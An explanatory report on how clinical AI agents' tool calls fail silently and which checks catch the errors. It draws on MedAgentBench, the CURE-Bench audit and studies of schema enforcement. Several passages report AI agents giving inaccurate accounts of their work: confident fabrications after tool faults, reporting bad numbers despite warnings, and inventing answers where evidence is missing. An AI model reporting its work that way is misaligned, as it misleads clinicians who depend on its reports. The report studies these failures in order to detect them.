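# Structured output and tool calls by language-model agents in clinical work: how wrong parameters get through, and what checks catch them

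## How a clinical agent turns a request into a tool call

A clinical agent is a language model that works inside a hospital's software. It runs in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next, whereas a medical chatbot answers a question in prose and leaves the doctor to act on the answer. The agent's tools connect to the electronic health record, where the hospital keeps patients' notes, test results and orders, so it can fetch a blood result, book a scan or prescribe a drug.

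A language model produces text, so to prescribe a drug it writes a short structured message, called a tool call, that other software executes. The message names a tool and gives a value for each of the tool's parameters, which are named inputs such as a patient identifier, a drug code or a dose. The software will usually reject a garbled message, but it may carry out a well-formed one that contains another patient's identifier.

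How much an agent may do without a person's approval varies. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, distinguish recommending an action from executing it, and say that current systems mostly fetch and prepare while clinicians make the final decisions. Experimental agents do much more. In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) ran an agent called MIRA through more than 500 emergency-department cases. It ordered tests, prescribed drugs and arranged admissions, using 11 tools with more than 85,000 options between them. MIRA worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off record system filled with past patients' data, so none of its orders reached a ward. Nearly all experiments on clinical agents are of this kind, so their error rates don't measure harm to patients.

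### The potassium order

Potassium in the blood must stay within a narrow range, because too little or too much can disturb the heartbeat. Laboratories report its level in milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L). MedAgentBench, a widely used set of test tasks for agents on a simulated medical record system, includes a rule for replacing potassium in which the agent orders 10 mEq for every 0.1 mEq/L the level is below 3.5.

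The clinician asks the agent to check the patient's latest potassium and, if it is low, order replacement. The request includes the dosing rule.

The model starts by planning. Here the plan is short: find the latest level, compare it with 3.5, work out a dose and place an order. Other requests can require much longer plans. One task in *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives the agent 14 tools and up to 100 steps to review the history of a patient with failing adrenal glands, judge whether the current steroid dose is adequate and write a management plan.

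Then the model has to choose a tool. It can't access the record system directly, so it works through the harness, the software that passes the model its instructions, parses its output and runs its tool calls. The harness gives the model a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema. Tool calls are usually written in JSON, a text format that uses brackets to group named fields and values. The schema is a machine-readable description of which fields the JSON must have and what type of value each may hold. For example, it might require that the patient field is present and that the dose is a number.

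The record system has its own expectations. Hospitals buy these systems from different vendors, and FHIR is the main standard for exchanging what is in them. FHIR breaks a health record into "resources", each a structured item with a fixed set of possible fields: Patient for a person, Observation for a lab result, MedicationRequest for a drug order. According to NIH's *Key FHIR Resources*, a guide from the US National Institutes of Health, release 5 of the standard defines 157 of them. HL7, the standards body behind FHIR, also specifies how software asks for them. A read is a GET request, which fetches data. A write, in the case of a new entry, is a POST request. The agent's first tool call is a read:

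`GET /Observation?patient=12345&code=2823-3`

The number 2823-3 is a clinical code, a standard identifier that means "potassium level" in any hospital that uses the LOINC coding system. MIRA, as Ferber and colleagues describe it, worked with six coding systems: ICD for diagnoses; LOINC for laboratory tests; ATC, NDC and RxNorm for drugs; and SNOMED CT for clinical concepts generally. Codes let software match tests without having to infer whether "K", "potassium" and "serum potassium" mean the same thing. But codes are nearly unreadable to a person, so a wrong one is hard to spot by eye.

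The harness sends the request, the record system returns the matching results as JSON, and the harness adds that text to the model's input. A patient who has been in hospital for a week may have a long list of potassium results, and the agent has to pick the latest, which is harder than it sounds. In *MedicalRSI* (2026), a model wrote itself reusable notes for MedAgentBench tasks. In its note for a related potassium task, it instructed the agent to go by the time of the observation and ignore both the order of the list and the time the entry was last updated. With the whole note, the agent's success rate on that task rose from 70% to 90%.

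The cutoff for "low" also varies between sources. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) uses a normal range of 3.3 to 5.1 mEq/L in a worked example. A level of 3.4 is normal on that range but triggers an order for 10 mEq under the MedAgentBench rule.

Suppose the latest level is 3.2. That is 0.3 below 3.5, or three steps of 0.1, and three times 10 mEq makes 30 mEq. The model now fills in the parameters for a write. The JSON body that travels with a write is its payload, and a simplified payload for this order looks like this:

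```
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/12345" },
  "medication": { "system": "NDC", "code": "[code for oral potassium]" },
  "dosageInstruction": { "dose": { "value": 30, "unit": "mEq" } }
}
```

The values of `status` and `intent` mark this as a live order rather than a draft or a proposal. `subject` identifies the patient. A real payload has more layers and fields, but the ones here contain the clinical meaning.

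The harness parses the text and sends it to the record system as a POST request. If the record system accepts the order, it returns the status "201 Created" and the location of the new entry, which the harness passes back to the model. The model then ends the task with a final answer, also in a structured format. On MedAgentBench, the answer is a list of values that the grading software can read, written as `FINISH([3.2])`, for example.

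### Five checks and five ways to fail them

For that order to do what the clinician wanted, five things must hold:

1. The tool call parses.
2. It fits the schema.
3. It refers to the right patient and the right codes.
4. Its values are clinically right.
5. It takes effect exactly once.

None of the studies uses this list, which is this report's own way of ordering the material. It runs roughly from errors that any parser will catch to errors that software can catch only if it is given something to compare the text with.

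If the payload is missing its last closing bracket, a JSON parser cannot find the end of the order and stops. The harness catches the error, or the record system does if the harness forwards the text without parsing it. HL7's FHIR standard assigns the status "400 Bad Request" to a resource that the server could not parse, and recommends that the server return a detailed explanation. Nothing has entered the chart at this point. The agent reads the error, adds the bracket and tries again.

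If the bracket is restored but the `subject` line is left out, the text still parses, but the order has no patient. To catch the omission, software has to compare the payload with a schema. HL7's *Resource MedicationRequest*, which defines a drug order in release 4 of the FHIR standard, requires status, intent, medication and subject to appear exactly once each. A server that applies this definition will reject the order, again with a 400. The harness can catch the error earlier through schema enforcement, which either restricts the model's output as it is written or rejects bad output afterwards. But the same definition makes `dosageInstruction` optional, so an order for potassium with no dose fits the base schema. A hospital that wants every order to have a dose must add that rule itself.

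From here on the text is well formed, and the question becomes what else the software knows. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, put this to a direct test. She started from correct MedAgentBench runs and made copies with one deliberate error in each, 416 faulty runs in all. Then she measured which errors a rule-based checker caught and which ones six language models caught when she asked them to judge the runs. The checker was ordinary software with access to the patient records but not to the benchmark's reference answers. Four of her eight error types match the potassium example closely:

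| Error placed in a correct run | Faulty runs | Caught by rule-based checker | Caught by the average judge | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another patient's identifier | 60 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| A valid code for the wrong test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Order never sent, but the run still treats it as done | 60 | 100% | 80% | 90% |

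If the potassium code is replaced with the code of another product, every field is still present, every value still has the right type, and the code is still real, so even a look-up in the official catalogue does not reveal the error. The rule-based checker caught none of these substitutions. Its rules covered patient identity, required lab checks, doses and reported values, but no rule checked that the code matched the drug the clinician had asked for. The record system would be no more likely to catch the error, because both the product and the patient in the order exist.

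A valid identifier that belongs to another patient is the same sort of error, but the checker caught every one because the task names the patient. A few lines of code can therefore compare the number in the request with the number in the payload. In a hospital, the harness could make the same comparison for the patient whose chart the clinician has open, but only if the harness is told which chart that is.

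The language-model judges did well on wrong codes, since a model can compare the request with the payload and detect that they concern different things. But when given the full run, the six judges also wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs. Ghafouri calculates that if one run in a hundred contained a fault, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would point to a real one. A clinician who gets three false warnings for each true one will probably start to dismiss the warnings.

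If the code is correct but the dose is changed from 30 to 300, the schema accepts it because the field takes numbers. A tenfold potassium overdose falls in the highest of Ghafouri's four levels of potential harm, which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining intervention and death. She assigned the levels by rule, and no clinician reviewed them. Her checker caught all 18 dose errors because it could calculate the right dose from the lab result and the dosing rule. Few real prescriptions come with a rule as simple as 10 mEq per 0.1. The judges had to rely on their own reading, and one of them, MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, passed four of the nine tenfold overdoses even when it was given the whole run.

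A cruder safeguard is a ceiling on the dose. It would stop 300 mEq if the hospital had set one, but it would do little about smaller errors. A sample hospital record in *EHR-R1* (2025) lists potassium chloride entries of 20, 40 and 60 mEq, so a ceiling has to be above 60 mEq to let ordinary orders through. Smaller errors are also easy to make. A program that computes (3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 in standard binary arithmetic gets slightly less than 3, and if it then rounds down to whole steps, it orders 20 mEq instead of 30.

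The last kind of error duplicates the order without changing its payload. The harness sends the POST and no reply arrives in time. The record system may never have received the order, or it may have stored the order and the reply was lost. The agent sees only a timeout in either case, so it sends the order again. If the first order was stored, the patient now has two orders for 30 mEq, 60 mEq in all, and each order passes every test of format, identity and dose when checked alone.

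MDN's *Idempotent* explains that repeating a GET request does no harm, while each repeated POST may add another entry. Nottingham's draft on retries quotes an older HTTP rule that client software must not automatically repeat requests like POST unless it has some way of knowing that the repeat is safe. An agent can repeat a request without breaking this rule, because the rule applies to the library that sends the request. If the agent reads "timeout" and writes the call again, the library would normally treat it as a new request.

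FHIR offers a remedy called conditional create, in which the sender attaches a search to the order. If the server finds no match, it creates the order; if it finds one, it ignores the new copy and reports success; if it finds several, it returns an error. But HL7 still labels the feature as for trial use and does not expect every server to support it. Where a server lacks it, the harness can read the chart after a timeout and look for the order before sending another. MedAgentBench cannot show whether an agent or a harness does this properly, because its server, as Ghafouri notes, acknowledges writes without saving them.

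### Silent failure

In software engineering, a silent failure is one after which the system continues or reports success, so nobody is alerted. A visible error, such as the 400 error for a missing bracket, instead stops the action and gives the agent a message it can use to correct the call.

Several recent papers define "silent failure" slightly differently. For Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, a failure is silent when the call appears to succeed but returns information inadequate for the task, and neither the user nor the agent is told. That definition suits calls that read data better than calls that act, such as an order for the wrong drug. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) classifies timeouts and invalid schemas as explicit failures, and a wrong result that no component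 detects as a silent one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, asks whether the error signal reached a human in a form they could act on. In a personal-assistant system with more than 4,000 automated tests, he counted at least 28 cases in eight weeks in which it did not.

The broad definition fits clinical work best because it covers both reads and writes. It also means that whether a failure is silent depends on the whole system. A wrong drug code is a silent failure unless software at the hospital exposes the error by comparing the code with the request.

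Reads can also fail without an error, and the agent then reasons correctly from bad data. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four versions of one search to a commercial database of people and their employers. The correct version, with the job level written as "vp" and the company size as "51,200", returned 28,417 results. Replacing "vp" with "vice_president" returned 0. Replacing the comma with a hyphen returned 160,884, the same count as with no size filter. Every reply had a success status. In clinical work, a search with a slightly wrong test code could return an empty list, which an agent could easily take to mean that the patient has had no potassium test.

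Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, found such behaviour in 11 of the 15 public research databases they probed, none of them a hospital record system. They also tested a harness that detects these faults, and it prevented far more wrong answers when it withheld the bad number than when it only warned the agent. On their own test tasks, agents with no protection gave a wrong answer in 74.0% of the runs with a silent fault. With a warning, the figure was still 70.1%, and the agents often mentioned the warning but reported the bad number anyway. When the harness withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agents then answered that they could not determine the count.

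Visible errors are better than silent ones, but an agent can make a worse, silent error while correcting a visible one. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a run in which a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, tried to update a patient's medication order and got an error because it had left out the document's identifier. The agent listed the patient's documents, found the most recent order, for the diabetes drug metformin, and filled in its identifier. The corrected call was well formed and produced no error message, but it overwrote the existing order when the agent should have created a new one.

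Agents do not always recover from tool faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on real faults, both visible ones, such as a refused permission, and silent ones, such as a truncated result. The agents reached a correct answer in 19% to 68% of these runs and ended with a confident fabrication in 6% to 26%.

The agent's final answer is a poor place for a busy clinician to look for errors, though it is the obvious one. In Ghafouri's experiment, none of the wrong doses, units or codes changed the final answer. The agent that orders 300 mEq finishes with `FINISH([3.2])`, just like the agent that orders 30 mEq. The judges, shown only the task and the final answer, could not tell the faulty runs from the correct ones, and with a general instruction to assess correctness and safety, they flagged 56% of the correct runs as unsafe.

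## The CURE-Bench audit: 342,515 tool calls with missing parameters

An agent's log of tool calls is a better place to look for errors than its final answer, and CURE-Bench, a 2025 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, required entrants to submit both. Language models answered questions about drug treatment, such as which drug suits a particular patient or what its label warns against. The contest drew 398 teams and 3,383 submissions, according to *NeurIPS CUREBench* (2025), a notice from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group behind it. Demirhan, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed their own team's logs in *Error Analysis of Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning in LLMs on NeurIPS CURE-Bench Challenge* and found 342,515 tool calls that had failed because a required parameter was missing, although the system that made them still answered 69.6% of the questions correctly.

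### The competition and the system

NeurIPS's *CURE-Bench* describes two tracks, one for models that answer from internal knowledge and one for agents that can call tools. The organisers generated the questions with a group of AI agents. According to the competition's own site, CURE-Bench (2025), the questions cover 12 tasks, most of which correspond to parts of a drug's package label, such as ingredients, warnings, dosage, and use in pregnancy or old age. The tools mostly look things up in public sources, such as drug labels held by the FDA, the US drug regulator. Agents had no patient records to read and no orders to place, so a failed call could deprive an agent of evidence but could not put a wrong order in a chart.

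A call to one of these tools looks much like a call to a record system. Cofala, Schrader and colleagues (2025), in *MedAI*, describe how TxAgent, an agent that many teams built on or compared themselves with, runs its calls through a shared library called ToolUniverse. To find out what a label says about pregnancy, an agent might write something like this:

`{"tool": "get_label_section", "parameters": {"drug_name": "metformin", "section": "pregnancy"}}`

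Without `drug_name`, the tool has nothing to look up and returns an error.

In *Plan–Act–Verify* (2025), Demirhan's team describes a system of the same name that makes two passes over each question. On the first, a planner lists the facts the answer depends on and proposes tool calls to find them. On the second, a tool agent queries a fixed list of sources, including FDA labels, the label archive DailyMed and the chemistry database PubChem. The system condenses the results into short snippets, which a model reads to pick an answer.

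According to the project page *Plan-Act-Verify Biomedical Reasoning*, the tool agent records both successful and failed calls, but a filter passes on at most ten facts, all from successful calls. The final prompt combines these facts with the planner's analysis and the question. If every call fails, the prompt contains no retrieved facts, but the answering model must still give one letter as its answer.

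Filtering out error messages is a reasonable way to keep a prompt clean, and other competitors did it too. June01's *CureAgent*, which came second in the tool-using track, includes a script that removes invalid tool messages before the final model receives the evidence. But filtering also hides the error from both the model that answers and the person who reads the answer, even though the tool returns a message about the missing parameter and the log records it.

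### 165 failed calls per question

Demirhan and colleagues audited 2,079 test questions, using the tool logs, the answer letters and the written explanations. They found 342,515 tool calls with missing parameters, an average of about 165 per question. These calls made up more than 99% of all failures. Fewer than 3,500 failures had other causes, such as timeouts or malformed JSON.

That is far too many to be explained by a model occasionally omitting a field. The final prompt had room for ten facts, so even ten failed attempts at each would total only 100.

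Retries are one likely source of these errors. Cofala and colleagues saw TxAgent call the same functions repeatedly because it had formatted the parameter names wrongly. A wrong name can produce a missing-parameter error: if the agent writes `drug` where the schema requires `drug_name`, the software reports `drug_name` as missing even though the agent supplied the value. A faulty tool definition in the harness would cause the same error on every question, however good the model. The total doesn't separate these causes, and if it pools the logs of several submissions, the average for a single run is lower than 165.

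Still, the errors are so uniform that a mismatch between the harness and the tools, multiplied by retries, seems a more likely cause than random mistakes by the model. Random mistakes would also include wrong types and invalid values, and probably in more than 1% of the failed calls.

The 342,515 failed calls don't give a failure rate without the number of calls that succeeded. The count comes from one system, audited by the team that built it. They knew the logs better than any outsider and had little reason to exaggerate errors in their own system, but the average of 165 failures per question may be specific to their code.

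The number is remarkable because a missing parameter is easy to catch. These calls failed, and the log recorded each failure, but the system kept submitting answers.

### How the system still scored 0.696

Most of the score came from what the model already knew. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored 52.0% without tools, and fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised that to 67.1%. Adding the planned look-ups raised the fine-tuned model's score to 69.6%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. *Plan–Act–Verify* reports an average gain from tools of 1.9 percentage points across all the models tested. On these figures, the fine-tuned model would have scored about 67% even if every tool call had failed, and it would still have looked like a respectable entry.

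Evidence helped other systems more. *CureAgent* (Xie and Zhang, 2025) tested Google's Gemini models on the competition's second test set, first alone and then with web search. It also gave one of the models the evidence TxAgent had collected.

| Answering model | Source of evidence | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Plan–act–verify tools | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | Plan–act–verify tools | 67.1% | 69.6% |
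| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Web search | 63.1% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | One TxAgent run | 63.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Web search | 67.8% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Web search | 71.0% | 81.3% |

The two teams used different models and tools, and probably different questions, so the table cannot show how many wrong answers the missing parameters caused. But gains of 7 to 12 points elsewhere suggest that working look-ups would have added more than 2.5 points.

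Tools can also add little because the agent retrieves enough evidence but doesn't follow it. Xie and Zhang examined 73 questions that TxAgent got wrong and attributed 65.8% of them to failures of reasoning or retrieval. In the vast majority of those, the agent had retrieved enough evidence but gave an answer that the evidence did not support. An agent that retrieves the label and ignores it can therefore score the same as one that never retrieves it. Nearly a third of the 73 were failures of format, in which the agent produced no readable final answer or wrote free text where it should have picked an option.

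*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) is a test designed to tell such cases apart, with 1,000 tasks in medicine and four other fields. When a task requires a tool, the tool returns a value that the model wouldn't guess, so a correct answer is good evidence that the model called the tool and used the result. A correct answer to a question about a drug label is usually weaker evidence, because the labels are public and large models have probably seen many of them in training.

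The CURE-Bench organisers' site lists the number, variety and correctness of tool calls among the measures they planned to use alongside accuracy. But mims-harvard's *CURE-Bench Starter Kit* (2025), the organisers' software for entrants, let teams leave the tool-use fields blank in the first round, while that round's test set gave them immediate feedback on their answers. A team could therefore spend weeks improving its score without being prompted to check whether its tools worked. The only tool count in the kit, the average number of tools per question, would not necessarily have helped, since an agent can use many tools unsuccessfully.

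### Different letters for repeated questions

Some questions in the test set shared a stem, the text before the answer options. The system gave a different letter in 154 of 155 repeats, which Demirhan and colleagues call extreme instability.

However, if metformin is option A in one copy of a question and option C in the other, a system that recommends metformin both times will give two different letters. The count of letters alone does not rule out such reordering of the options. One reason to suspect it is that the organisers' site lists "option order robustness" among the planned measures, meaning that a system should still answer correctly when the options change places.

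The figure is also too high for instability alone to explain easily. Suppose that each question has four options and that each repeat is compared with one earlier copy:

| Options in the second copy | How the system answers | Different letters expected in 155 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | Always chooses the same option | 0 |
| Same order | Picks a letter at random | About 116 |
| Shuffled at random | Always chooses the same option | About 116 |
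| Every option moved | Always chooses the same option | 155 |

A system that picked letters at random would give the same answer again about 39 times, and this one did so once. The result looks more like a fairly consistent system answering questions whose options had changed order, or questions that shared a stem but offered different options. The calculation would change if some stems appeared many times and the audit counted any disagreement among the copies, because at least two of the random answers would then almost always differ.

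The system was not stable, however. When Cofala and colleagues reordered options A, B, C and D as B, D, A, C, so that none kept its place, accuracy generally fell. Some models evidently respond to an option's position as well as its content. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) built the ReMedQA benchmark around this weakness, altering the options in three standard sets of medical questions and measuring reliability as well as accuracy.

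Only a comparison of the chosen options' text would show whether plan–act–verify changed its recommendations. Without it, the 154 repeats show only that the letters changed. They are also weak evidence of how much identical runs vary, because measuring that requires sending exactly the same prompt more than once.

A system can also appear consistent when it isn't. The last stage of Xie and Zhang's pipeline makes the answers to identical queries agree, so the user sees one stable answer and never sees the disagreement that could have served as a warning.

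### The proposed audit

Demirhan and colleagues use these findings to derive a protocol for auditing deployed medical AI systems. It combines interface validation, consistency checks and evidence monitoring, and needs only standard logs, with no extra human labelling.

Interface validation checks that each tool call meets the tool's requirements. Rejecting an incomplete call is simple, but making sure that somebody responds to the rejection is harder. In a system like plan–act–verify, one test call to each tool before the run would expose a faulty definition, and a limit on identical failures would stop a retry loop on the first question. The test calls need repeating whenever the tools change, and tool libraries change quickly. ToolUniverse grew from just over 200 tools to more than 600, and Xie and Zhang found that TxAgent's accuracy on the validation questions fell from 92.0% to 87.5%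 with the larger library.

The consistency checks apply to repeated questions. For multiple-choice tests, they should compare the content of the chosen options and ignore the letters. In a hospital, an equivalent check would compare the drug, dose and route in two answers about the same patient, since the wording may vary harmlessly.

The third element, called evidence-first monitoring in the audit, is to treat the outcomes of tool calls as results in their own right. The system would store each answer with a record of which calls succeeded, which failed and what evidence reached the final prompt. Demirhan's team could then compare the model's accuracy on questions where it had at least one retrieved fact with its accuracy where it had none. They would learn far more about the tools from this comparison than from the overall score, although the two groups of questions might also differ in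 difficulty.

The harness could use the same record to tell a clinician, in a note beside the recommendation, that no label look-up had succeeded. If the recommendation goes to another language model, a note might not be enough, since the agents that Dip and colleagues tested usually reported bad numbers despite a warning. When a recommendation depends on a drug's label, the harness should probably withhold it until the look-up succeeds.

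This monitoring would have exposed the 342,515 failures on the first day, but it would miss a complete call that named the wrong drug, because the tool would return that drug's label and the log would record a success.

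## What schema enforcement catches and what it lets through

Schema enforcement could have prevented most of the failed CURE-Bench calls. It comes in two forms, and a harness can use both. Constrained decoding limits what the model can write, while validation checks the finished text and sends any errors back.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Constrained decoding intervenes just before the software picks a token.

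Software first compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which tokens may follow any partial text. Suppose the schema for a drug order allows two values for `status`, "active" and "draft", and the model has just written `"status": "`. With invented probabilities, and treating each word as one token, the next step looks like this:

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed by the grammar | Probability after masking |
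|---|---|---|---|
| active | 0.60 | Yes | 0.92 |
| ordered | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| draft | 0.05 | Yes | 0.08 |
| All others | 0.10 | No | 0 |

The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the rest by their sum, here 0.65, so that they add up to 1 again. If it picks "active", the grammar allows only a closing quotation mark next. The grammar also allows the order's last bracket only after every required field has appeared, so the model can't omit the bracket or the patient. A dose of 300 still gets through, because any digit may follow a 30.

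*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) calculates how masking affects accuracy. Z is the sum of the allowed probabilities at each step. If the schema permits the correct answer, and the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same, masking divides the probability of that answer by the product of the Zs across all steps. No Z can exceed 1, so the probability can't fall. In the table, the probability of "active" rises from 0.60 to 0.92, but the probability of the wrong value "draft" rises too. If the order should be "on-hold" and the schema doesn't include that value, the model can only write something false.

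### Validation and retry

In the second form, the model writes freely, and a parser and a schema validator check the result. For a FHIR resource, the harness can also call the server's `$validate` operation, which compares the resource with the standard and returns a list of errors and warnings. The harness adds the list to the model's input and the model tries again, usually up to a fixed number of attempts.

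Flexpa's *LLM FHIR Eval* tested such a loop by asking models to turn 14 clinical notes into valid sets of FHIR resources. Claude Sonnet 4 passed on 7 notes with instructions alone, and on all 14 with worked examples and up to ten calls to `$validate`. GPT-4.1 improved from 6 to 11. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 2 passes in 14 attempts to 1 in 18, so a list of errors is of little use to a model that can't act on it. Because Flexpa added the examples and the validator together, the gains can't be attributed to the validator alone.

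Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished output fits, on the first attempt, whatever part of the schema the software enforces. Validation guarantees only that the harness will block any output that fails the check, and the model may never produce one that passes. However, a validator can apply rules that are awkward to put in a grammar. *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, which covers data extraction from clinical text, gives the example of a local rule that a malignant diagnosis must come with a treatment plan.

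A retry can also let a wrong value through, as in the overwritten metformin order, because any value of the right type clears a missing-field error.

One gap in constrained decoding is that it guarantees output that fits the schema only if the model finishes. If the model reaches its output limit halfway through an order, the text doesn't parse, even though every token so far is legal.

Refusals are also difficult because a model can't decline in prose when the grammar permits only JSON, and without a grammar, a prose refusal breaks the parser. Some models return nothing. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) got empty output from one Gemma 4 model in 35 of 40 constrained trials. The model did the same on questions it could easily have answered, so he attributed the empty output to a poor fit between the model and the grammar software.

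Providers differ in which schema features they support. If a service ignores rules about ranges or formats, it guarantees only that the output follows the rest of the schema. Software that enforces schemas on open models can also fail. In *LEAF*, a study that extracts symptoms from records of traditional Chinese medicine, the model Phi-4 sometimes wrapped its JSON in formatting marks that the constraint should have excluded. Across three models, 96% to 100% of the constrained outputs were valid. A harness should therefore validate the output even when a provider guarantees that it will match the schema.

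### Valid output with wrong contents

*Enabling Episode-Level Transparency in Value-Based Care Through Large Language Model-Driven Provider Directories* (Kodan, 2026) shows the gap between form and content in a chatbot that Kodan built to help patients choose a doctor or hospital. The chatbot had to match each question to an episode of care, such as a knee replacement with everything before and after it, then rank providers using tables of synthetic costs and quality scores. Kodan told the models to return strict JSON and not to invent providers or costs. Four models answered 87 questions each, and between 96.6% and 100% of their answers contained parseable JSON.

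| Model | Right episode | Right top provider | Numbers exactly right | Unsupported provider or combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 59.8% | 79.3% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90.8% | 41.4% | 58.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 48.3% | 40.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89.7% | 42.5% | 29.9% | 47.1% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 sometimes failed to produce parseable JSON, yet GPT-4o was the most accurate of the four models. A hospital that chose a model by its parse rate would therefore have rejected the most accurate one. All the correct numbers were in the prompt, so these errors came from selecting and copying them. An agent also selects and copies numbers when it moves a lab result into an order.

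Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, examined errors in both format and content using 30 German outpatient reports on patients with multiple sclerosis. They first asked GPT-4o mini for a table with a plain-language prompt. Over 30 outputs, it misnamed columns 113 times and left out 18. A stricter instruction to follow the structure raised these counts to 147 and 21. The provider's structured-output function reduced both to zero.

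The next errors were values in the wrong format, such as badly written dates. Declaring a type for each field and listing the permitted answers where possible cut these from 8 to 1 for GPT-4o, but only from 81 to 42 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. With all these measures and the team's best prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still disagreed with the neurologists' reference on 58 of 540 values.

Comparing outputs from different models helped reduce content errors. Poser and colleagues ran three models from different companies and kept a value only if at least two agreed. The rate of true errors, which excludes defensible readings and dates within a month of the reference, was 1.48%, compared with about 2% for neurologists. The 1.48% figure somewhat understates the error rate, because the team dropped values without a majority instead of counting them as errors and had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports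 used for testing.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), a larger test with similar results, scored 21 models separately on whether their JSON fitted the schema and whether each value was right. On 5,000 questions about short texts, GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.9% of the time but got only 82.5% of the values right, and fewer than half of its answers had every field right. GLM-4.7 got the most values right, at 83.0%. On transcripts of long meetings, no model got more than 23.7% of the values right.

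The scoring is harsh, since "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a list in a different order loses points. The company behind the benchmark also has a model in the ranking. But some errors would matter in a patient's chart. One model changed an age range of "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", which no schema would catch.

Singh and colleagues also reran three models on 115 meeting transcripts with the provider enforcing the schema. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. Valid output rose from 86.0% to 95.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

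The most complete clinical pipeline of this kind, described in *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (2026), turns notes into FHIR using both forms of enforcement and a search for suitable codes. A manual check of 20 notes found 42 remaining errors, of which only 3 were schema violations. The other 39 were 17 missed items, 12 codes at the wrong level of detail, 8 wrongly linked items and 2 invented items.

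Tool calls show the same shift. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) gave an agent the same information about its tools either in prose or as JSON Schema. With schemas, the average number of invalid calls per run fell from 5.39 to 3.72, while valid but unhelpful calls rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Detailed error messages changed neither average. The model had only half a billion weights and never completed a task under any condition, so the results are weak evidence about how a capable agent would behave.

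*ToolMisuseBench* (2026), by the same researchers, injects faults such as timeouts and changed tool interfaces into simulated tasks. They used 1,000 test tasks to compare simple scripted agents that contained no language model. An agent that repaired its calls from the schema recovered from about half of the timeouts and interface changes, while the basic agent recovered from none. The repairs did not raise the task completion rate, which was 25% for both agents.

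### Required fields with nothing to put in them

A schema can also cause errors. If a field is required and the record has no value for it, a model must either break the schema or make up a value. In the reports that Poser and colleagues used, models had trouble distinguishing a patient who uses no walking aid from a report that doesn't mention one.

Usman measured the effect directly. He showed 13 models a social-media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but none of the text of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. The honest answer is that the post doesn't show this. He asked for the answer in prose, in JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option, and in JSON with required fields and no such option. The table gives the share of answers that described a reaction anyway, for seven of the models:

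| Model | Prose | JSON with a way out | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case because its prose answers show that it could detect that the evidence was missing. Haiku scored 0% in the last column because it refused in prose every time, which is honest but would crash a program that expects JSON. Usman also tested six models with required fields and an explicit instruction not to infer sentiment, and the instruction made no difference for four of them.

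In a second test, GPT-5.5 filled in a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. One required field had a fixed list of moods, and the model chose one in all 20 trials. In a free-text field for a quotation from the customer, it never invented one and wrote instead that none was available. When given the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the missing transcript caused the unsupported answers. A required allergy field that offers only "yes" and "no" has the same defect as the list of moods, because the model can't record that the answer is unknown.

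The simplest remedy is to allow null or "unknown" in every field for which the record may lack the information. *LEAF* does this by giving each symptom three possible values: present, absent and not mentioned. In Usman's test, allowing an "unknown" value worked for GPT-5.5 and mostly for Opus, but all nine open-weight models still invented a reaction in at least 60% of trials. Constrained decoding didn't help. Usman gave five of those nine models a grammar that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in about 200 trials they never used it for the mood, the themes or the sample reaction. Anyone who relies on an "unknown" value has to test whether the chosen model uses it.

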